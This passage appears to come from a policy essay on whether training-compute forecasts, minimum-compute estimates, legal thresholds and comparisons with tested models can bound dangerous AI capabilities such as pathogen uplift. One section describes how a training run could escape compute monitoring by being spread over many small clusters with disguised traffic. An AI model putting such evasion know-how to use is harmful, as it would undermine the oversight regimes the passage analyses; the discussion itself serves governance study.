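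Recent studies have had more success by choosing their tasks carefully and extrapolating over shorter distances. The best results come from Apple, where Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where *Q* is the score, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and *A* and α are constants for each test. They trained 130 models, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve tests the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are small errors, but the biggest models had only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the formula needed training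 data from models that could already do the task to some degree. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy.

Longer extrapolations go wrong more easily, even when the curve fits the early data well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-weight model to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short description, every curve closely matched the early data. The curve based on loss missed the final score by 9 points, while the curve based on how well the model predicted expert solutions to the task missed by 0.3. To use the second method for a dangerous task, a developer would first need a set of expert solutions to it.

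How far a forecast extrapolates also matters when models have to write out an answer. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how many maths problems a 12-billion-weight model would solve. Their forecasts from compute became reliable only when the data included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

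The studies most relevant to AI safety deal with agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six forecasting methods would have predicted later models' scores from earlier ones, using 38 models and six ordinary question-and-answer tests. For leading models, predicting scores from compute alone gave a typical error of 12 points. Using the release date to estimate a general capability score, and then predicting test scores from that, reduced the error to 8 points. Dates probably did better because they also reflect algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a given ability.

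Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how agents would perform in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they expected 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they expected 55% and 66%. The gap between the two SWE-bench figures is far larger than the typical error of their method. Such a gap was already visible in a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the problems with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. They also left out recent gains from inference compute and warned that this might make their forecasts too low.

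Other researchers predict an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose roughly in line with compute over four orders of magnitude. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's compute was divided between size and data. This good fit to known models does not test how well the trend predicts new ones. They estimated most of the horizons from other tests, and they call the evidence limited because it covers only two families and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

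*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests to put 179 models on a single capability scale. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval spans more than a factor of eleven, and it assumes that the trend continues. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend, and they note that progress might slow.

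### Why an error band does not give an upper bound

A forecast gives the most likely result and a range around it. An upper bound has to hold for the most capable model the planned run could produce, so its validity depends on the upper tail of the forecast errors, the part forecasters know least about.

Suppose a model must score 50% on some test to cause a certain harm, and a developer predicts that its planned model will score 40%. The prediction method has a typical error of 8.2 points, the lowest that Pimpale and his colleagues achieved. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about an 11% chance of exceeding 50%, so the developer cannot rule out the harm even if the forecast is excellent.

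The assumption of a normal distribution is hard to check. Without it, a developer can rely only on the errors of past forecasts. If *n* earlier forecasts were comparable to the new one, the chance that the next model will exceed its forecast by more than any earlier model did is 1/(*n* + 1). After five successful predictions, as in the particle-physics study, the chance is one in six. Reducing it to one in a thousand would require 999 comparable forecasts, and nobody has trained that many leading models.

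A fitted curve describes only the methods behind its data, so it may not apply to the next model. Schaeffer and Levi fitted their curve to the Pythia family of models. It levels off at a success rate of about 14% for a single attempt at each GSM8K maths problem, however much compute one adds. Krajewski's team trained models with less than twice the compute of the largest Pythia model, but took a tenth of the training text from a collection of worked maths problems. The size of the reported errors implies that those models scored around 58%, so the apparent ceiling came from how the Pythia models were trained.

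The ceiling also disappeared for Pythia itself once the models could try each problem about 100 times. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in a test of 100 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts that chance is 63%, and over a million the model would succeed about 100 times. How much this matters depends on the harm. A hacker can try thousands of attacks and see at once which one works, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to check a single answer. When a model acts on its own initiative, a rare success can cause harm without anyone having to recognise it.

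### Which decisions a forecast can support

Companies already stake very large sums on these predictions. Before it trained GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used about a thousandth of the compute. It wrote that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, calls training compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment, but suggests that the connection has weakened as developers rely more on later training and on inference. One could reasonably argue that safety decisions should not require stronger proof than investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

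That argument works for decisions to take precautions. If a harm would be a hundred times as great as the burden of the precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. An 11% chance is far enough above that threshold that an error of a few percentage points would not change the decision. The developer also has this estimate before training, in time to prepare tests and improve security.

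Skipping the precaution is harder to justify. With normally distributed errors of 8.2 points, the predicted score would have to be at least 19 points below the minimum requirement for the model to have less than a 1% chance of reaching it. For a moderate harm and a familiar kind of model, a developer might be able to show such a margin. For a pandemic, an acceptable chance would be thousands of times smaller, and no record of past forecasts is long enough to show that the chance is that low. People harmed by a pathogen also can't recover from one bad forecast the way an investor who spreads losses over many projects can.

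Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track specific levels of capability. Forecasts of specific abilities work best when smaller models already have some success at the task. If no earlier model can do the task, Krajewski's method would discard every data point as too close to chance, and the developer would have no curve to extrapolate.

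## The least compute that could produce a dangerous model

A developer who has forecast a planned model's ability still needs a minimum requirement to compare it with. The comparison would be much easier if that minimum were an amount of training compute. Suppose nobody could produce a model with some dangerous capability with less than *R* FLOP. A developer planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would then only have to check that 10²³ was well below *R*, and could skip forecasting loss and test scores.

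Nobody has found such an *R*. Researchers usually estimate how much computation produced something that already has the ability, such as an existing model or a human brain. That amount is enough to produce the ability, but the minimum could be far lower.

### The cheapest model that can already do it

The simplest estimate is the training compute of the smallest run whose model has shown the dangerous ability. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, collected such records for general test scores. As of September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used the least training compute, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of any known model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. A critic of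 Scher's post predicted that about 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough a year later, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴, and Scher thought this quite likely.

Records like these can be far above the true minimum, because developers usually try to build the best model they can afford rather than the cheapest one that passes a test. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions, although both used the same amount of training compute.

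The method has a worse drawback for dangerous capabilities, because it yields no figure until somebody has trained a dangerous model. The lack of a known dangerous model below some amount of compute is also weak evidence that none could be trained with so little. If no model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP has helped anyone make a pathogen, it may be because nobody trained a model of that size on the right data, or because nobody elicited the ability.

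### A human lifetime of learning

The human brain provides an example that does not depend on what developers have tried. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. A person aged about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to

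10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Ajeya Cotra used this comparison in Bio Anchors, her 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" for the compute that a general intelligence needs.

By this estimate, an experienced virologist's brain has performed on the order of 10²⁴ operations since birth, and the virologist knows everything that a novice would want from a model. If no run below 10²⁶ FLOP could produce such a model, then every method of training a machine, including those nobody has invented, would need about a hundred times as much computation as the virologist did, and no known law of physics or theorem of computer science implies this.

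One objection is that the virologist did not start from nothing, because evolution had already shaped the brain. Cotra estimated the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little to pass on much detailed knowledge. Evolution may instead have passed on a very efficient way of learning, which nobody knows how to reproduce. Current models learn much less from each word than people do. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about a hundred lifetimes of experience at human reading speed.

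Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, since several companies could have afforded a run that size and none had produced such a model. Even when she assumed a human lifetime was the right comparison, her median was about 10²⁸ FLOP. Her other comparisons gave much higher figures, and the whole forecast spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

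The brain's compute is not a safe lower limit either. A model that helps a novice with one pathogen needs only a small part of what a virologist knows, and it does not need to see or walk. There is also no reason to think that the brain learns as efficiently as possible.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used human writing as their standard instead of the human brain. Their Direct Approach converts a model's loss into the number of tokens a judge must read to tell the model's text from a person's. Liu based the figure of 200 years of global GDP on this approach.

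An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a person and the model each were to write any given token. Every token of human text would then shift the evidence by *L* − *E* on average, where *L* is the model's loss and *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor. If the judge begins with even odds and stops on reaching a confidence of γ, the average number of tokens is approximately

K = s · (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E)

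Human experts miss most of the clues, so they need more text than the ideal judge by a factor of *s*, the slowdown.

For Chinchilla, the corrected scaling law in the previous section gives *L* − *E* ≈ 0.157. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to recognise its text with 90% confidence. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses a median slowdown factor of about 53, which raises the number to roughly 600 tokens, or one page.

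A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a model's text to pass as human for that long, *L* − *E* would have to fall to about 0.017. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, *L* − *E* shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is about C^(−0.178) with the corrected constants. The model would then need about 300,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The original constants give about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred times more. The slowdown is even less certain. It comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, whose answers imply a 70% range from about 10 to 290.

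Better measurements could narrow these ranges but would not make the result a minimum requirement. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model must be as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. They stress that a competent model need not resemble an expert, since a program can play Go very well in a way no human would. Likewise, a model could give a novice correct laboratory advice in prose that anyone would recognise as machine-written. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft-upper bound" on the compute needed because someone may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating human text. It lowered its own estimates for that reason.

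### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress also puts any minimum requirement out of date, as researchers keep finding better designs, training methods and data. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

R(t) = R(0)/gᵗ

and it comes within a smaller budget *C* after

t = log(R(0)/C) / log g

Effective compute describes the same progress as what a developer gains from a fixed amount of compute. If new methods need a third of the compute that an older reference method needed, a 10²⁴ FLOP run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

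Suppose an ability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. The requirement must fall a hundredfold to come within a budget of 10²² FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, this takes log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, it takes 1.1 years. Both rates come from published estimates, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives them as the two ends of the range.

The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and his colleagues, who fitted a formula to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula related performance to compute and date, so the effect of the date measured how much methods had improved. Ho has since described several weaknesses of the study in Epoch AI's newsletter. The 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The formula also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any time. Parker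 Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, showed that this could seriously distort the estimate. For example, if the laboratories with the best methods also tend to do the largest training runs, the formula counts some of the gain from their methods as a gain from compute.

The higher figure comes from Scher, who took each level of the Artificial Analysis index and found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Scher then drew a line through these records from 2023 to 2025 for each level. The lines implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and about 30,000 a year, and some of them connected only two models. The median factor was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines was 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

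A critic argued that a few notoriously inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had made later models look like great improvements. Scher repeated the calculation without the two models most likely to have had this effect. The median was still 16, and the average was 44. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and reasoning models get part of their score from inference compute, which the method does not count. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's is 10 times, with an interval from 2 to 50.

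Controlled experiments give lower estimates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. It trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. The experiment left out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and expert-written data, which have probably driven much of the recent progress.

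| What the estimate measures | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments with public data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 10.2 years |
| Statistical model of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 2.0 years |
| Cheapest models at each test level, 2023–2025, median | 16 times | 1.7 years |
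| The same, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 years |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's method is the most relevant to how soon a low-compute run could match today's best model, because it measures exactly that. Its results include the benefits of learning from stronger models, which a low-compute run can use once those models exist. For an ability that no model has yet, there is no earlier result to improve on, and none of these methods measures how quickly the compute it requires is falling.

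All of these estimates also measure general ability. The compute required for one dangerous skill could fall much faster if somebody assembled good training data for it. Progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7. That is roughly two years of progress at the usual rate, and it would have wiped out the margin of a developer who had allowed for a factor of five.

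Cotra's forecast shows how much a wrong rate of algorithmic progress can distort an estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later data and finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. She had based her figure mostly on a study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on that figure than on any other major part of the model. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 150. An error that size changes the predicted date in a forecast, but would eliminate a margin of two orders of magnitude in a bounding calculation.

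### Gains that grow with scale

A single rate *g* implies that better methods help small and large runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100, whereas Ho's 2024 study implies a factor of 22,000 for the same period.

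Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as runs get larger. Gundlach and his colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

The reason is that the two losses fall at different rates. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is a/C^p for the old method and b/C^q for the new one, with *q* greater than *p*. If the new method matches the old one with compute C/f, then

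f = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

The saving *f* therefore grows with *C*, even without further inventions. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and his colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The total is a factor of about 3,400, or 2.1 per year. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

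These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho describes the step from such small runs to modern ones as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". If the finding holds, some of the progress that looked like steady invention came from developers getting more out of the transformer as they scaled it up, since the training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. A cap on training compute would stop that part of the progress, and the minimum requirement might then fall by less than a factor of 3 a year.

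The total below 100 applies to runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, ten million times smaller than the 10²² FLOP in the example above. At 10²² FLOP, the same study estimates savings in the thousands, so algorithmic progress could still make small runs dangerous. Gundlach and his colleagues also warn that a method that looks useless in small experiments could be a large improvement at scale, so a developer's own tests might not reveal it.

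*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing, add up to less than a factor of 10. One of its examples is nanochat, a small public project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the cost. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data. Only the algorithms and the data clearly reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. Yet the same author expects a future kind of AI to reach human-level intelligence with very little compute, and slow progress within the current approach would not protect against that.

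### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Governments have written compute thresholds into law without knowing the minimum compute needed for any harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose systemic risk have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

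A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, reflecting the concern that specialised data could make a much smaller model dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure.

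The compute thresholds in proposed international treaties range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a million. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted one of the strictest proposals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval. Inspectors would see the code and data for the monitored runs and permit only techniques on an approved list.

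They would rather limit models by capability, but they say "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" before training what a new model will be able to do. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They also point out that some models close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, were only slightly above their limit, and that algorithms will have improved by the time any treaty takes effect. They base their numbers on experience with models of this size, which appeared safe with the algorithms of mid-2025.

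This is a reasonable way to choose a precaution, and it is not presented as a bounding calculation. The draft also treats algorithmic progress as a threat to the scheme. If the compute needed falls threefold every year, the limits must fall as fast, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Many people who would accept a limit on training runs would reject this. But without some such restriction, 10²² FLOP could be enough in a few years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now.

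### Selecting models for scrutiny and declaring the rest safe

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and more inference compute can improve a model without bringing it over any threshold. She recommended updating thresholds as the field changes and measuring risk by more than compute.

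Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these facts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that compute is still the best first filter, partly because an outsider can check it. They say regulators should decide on safeguards by examining the models that the filter selects.

Hooker's examples refute the claim that every model below a threshold is safe, since one dangerous small model is enough to do so. They are a much weaker objection to using a threshold as a filter, which is useful if the models it selects are more likely to be dangerous than the rest, even if it misses some. How many misses are acceptable depends on what happens to the missed models. The EU can still designate a model that its filter missed, but under MIRI's draft nobody would check a run below 10²² FLOP, so the draft relies on such runs being harmless.

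The two uses also require thresholds to move in opposite directions. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a filter meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise. A limit below which models are supposed to be safe has to fall, because the same compute produces more capable models every year. A number fixed in a statute will therefore become too low for the first use and too high for the second. How quickly this happens is hard to predict, even for the simpler purpose of catching the leading models. For example, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If its count covers everything that California's law counts, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

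### Spreading a run over many small clusters

A limit on training compute works only if somebody can detect the runs that exceed it. Peter Barnett writes that a threshold depends on two conditions: training an advanced model must require a large, monitored cluster of chips, and any model people can train below the threshold must be harmless. Algorithmic progress threatens both conditions, and distributed training, which splits one model's training across separate clusters, threatens the first.

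MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, they would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, with $50 million worth of chips, would take about 15 days if they could work together without losing efficiency, and each would be small enough not to require monitoring.

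In practice they would lose some efficiency, because the clusters must keep exchanging weight updates over ordinary internet connections. The draft counts clusters as one if the links between them are faster than 25 gigabits per second, and it limits their memory to make joint training harder. Barnett suggests governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or rely on intelligence agencies. Each step makes monitoring more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

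Distributed training makes a large run easier to hide but does not lower the minimum compute needed for a dangerous model. Algorithmic progress could eventually lower that minimum until there is no large run to hide. A single 16-chip cluster can perform 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so once a dangerous ability needs no more than that, one cluster is enough. In Barnett's limiting case, someone can train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, and he expects limits on compute to stop working at that point. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ in a month. If an ability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, a month on that card would be enough after seven and a half years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after two years if it falls by a factor of 60.

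## Comparing a planned model with one already tested

Nobody knows how little compute could produce a dangerous model, but testers have checked many existing models for dangerous abilities. A developer can set a relative bound by choosing one of these models as a reference and arguing that the planned model will be no more capable. If the reference cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the planned model should not be able to either.

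Let *A_ref* be the reference model's true ability, *A_new* the planned model's and *R* the minimum requirement. Tests are supposed to show that *A_ref* < *R*, and a comparison of effective compute is supposed to show that *A_new* ≤ *A_ref*. If both hold, *A_new* < *R*. The developer doesn't need to express *R* in FLOP or convert a predicted loss into a test score. The argument also avoids extrapolation, because the planned model would fall within the range of models that already exist. Abilities that appear suddenly at larger scales, which are a problem for forecasts, are therefore not a problem here.

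### What the comparison assumes

A relative bound assumes that ability rises with effective compute, that the planned model and the tested one have similar data and training recipes, and that testers have brought out everything the tested model can do.

The premise about compute has to hold for the dangerous ability itself as well as for general test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho found tasks on which scores got worse with scale, and on such a task the smaller model would be more capable. Luck can also matter, as it did for the small models that learned addition, so a planned model could outperform a reference model trained with slightly more compute.

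Differences in how two models were trained can be just as misleading. A tester who had found Gopher harmless might have wrongly concluded that Chinchilla, trained with roughly the same compute, was no more capable. Data matters even more for a narrow skill, since a small model trained on a large collection of virology papers could know more virology than a larger general model. A company can check for such differences if it trained both models, but it rarely knows how a competitor's model was trained.

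The premise about elicitation is the hardest to defend, because a test shows only the least that the reference model can do. A developer could have argued from GPT-4 Turbo's first score on the buffer overflow tests that a somewhat weaker model would score 5% at most. But the weaker model might have scored far higher with the Naptime software, so the conclusion could have been false even if both premises about training were true. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The company has at times treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

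A year of public use can partly make up for incomplete tests, because millions of people will have tried things that the testers did not. This is good evidence about common kinds of misuse but weak evidence about pathogens, because very few people try to make them and those who do would do it in secret.

### A year of algorithmic progress

Suppose that the reference used 10²⁴ FLOP and that tests found no dangerous ability. A year later, the developer plans a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third as much. The two figures are not directly comparable, because methods have improved in the meantime. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP that takes place *t* years after the reference has an effective compute of

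C_eff = C · gᵗ

With algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, the planned run comes to 3 × 10²³ × 3 = 9 × 10²³ FLOP, 10% below the reference. At 60 times a year, the higher figure from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it comes to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the reference.

The bound holds only if *g* is below 10²⁴ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3.3. Ho's best guess is 10 and Scher's is 20, so on their estimates the bound probably fails, though it could still hold because both of their intervals start at 2. For the bound to hold even at 60 times a year, a developer would have to keep the run below 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

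A reference model also goes out of date. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would match this one after 13 months at the lower rate of algorithmic progress and after three and a half months at the higher rate. The comparison is most convincing when almost no time has passed between the two models. If a company trains a large model and a small one in the same month, with the same data and methods, gᵗ is close to 1 and the uncertainty about algorithmic progress hardly matters. A relative bound is then probably the best compute-based argument a developer can make.

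### What post-training adds

The rate of 3 times a year covers only pretraining. A fair comparison must also allow for possible improvements in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, tools and inference compute since the reference model was new.

The simplest correction is to add the extra operations to the total. Fine-tuning takes the usual six operations per weight per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar count for reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a second reference model computes how probable that answer was, and the developer then trains the first model on it. The first two steps take two operations each per weight per token and the last takes six, for a total of ten. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 10 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, this adds 10 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 10²² FLOP, which is less than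 0.2% of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to pretrain it on 10 trillion tokens.

Post-training adds few operations but can have a large effect, so counting operations greatly understates what it does. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a better unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with *C* FLOP reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need *C′* FLOP to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

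They calculated this from other researchers' results. In one case, a GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the most promising. With this help, a version with 6 billion weights beat an unaided version with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Most of the techniques they studied helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20.

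| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
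| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

These figures are from 2023, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in them. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. If extra pretraining barely improves a score, even a modest technique looks enormously valuable. One estimate for a maths model came to 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates for that model implausibly high. The combined gain from several techniques is also probably smaller than the product of their separate gains.

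A relative bound faces a further difficulty because most of the figures are lower limits. If an improved small model beats a model that used 26 times as much compute, the gain is more than 26, by an unknown amount. The developer needs an upper limit on the gain that post-training could bring, and Davidson and colleagues list finding one among their questions for future research.

### Reasoning models

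In 2025, Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. A comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave a central estimate of about 10 times, within a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

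In the worked example, a factor of 10 for reasoning training would raise the planned run from 9 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the reference, even with slow algorithmic progress. This assumes that the reference model had no reasoning training; if both models had the same kind, the gain would largely cancel out. The rate of 60 times a year already includes post-training, so a developer who used that rate and also multiplied by 10 would count the gain from reasoning training twice.

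The estimate of 10 is rough. Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, while gains were largest in subjects such as maths, where a computer can easily check the answer. Epoch AI could not predict how much scores on a given test would improve, and a developer would need that prediction for a dangerous task.

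About half of the gain for the Claude models came from the training and half from longer thinking. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer. A relative bound therefore has to specify how much inference compute each model may use. If users let the new model think for longer than testers let the reference model think, the new model may do better even if its training was worse.

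Comparing models by training compute alone can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made it worthwhile to shift the balance towards post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, a developer could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

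One recent result suggests a limit on these gains. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that earn a reward, so a model that never produces a good answer has nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this with several small Qwen models. In one experiment, the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 produced the desired text in 0.0% of attempts, and reinforcement learning did not get it to produce the text even once. If a developer could show that a planned model would start from zero on a dangerous task, reinforcement learning alone might not be enough to teach the model that task.

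However, this would be a fragile basis for a bound. A suitably fine-tuned version of the same model produced the desired text 42.8% of the time before reinforcement learning began. Somebody with good examples of the dangerous task could likewise use fine-tuning to give a model the start it lacks. A measured rate of zero also doesn't prove that an answer is impossible, since it might still turn up once in a million attempts.

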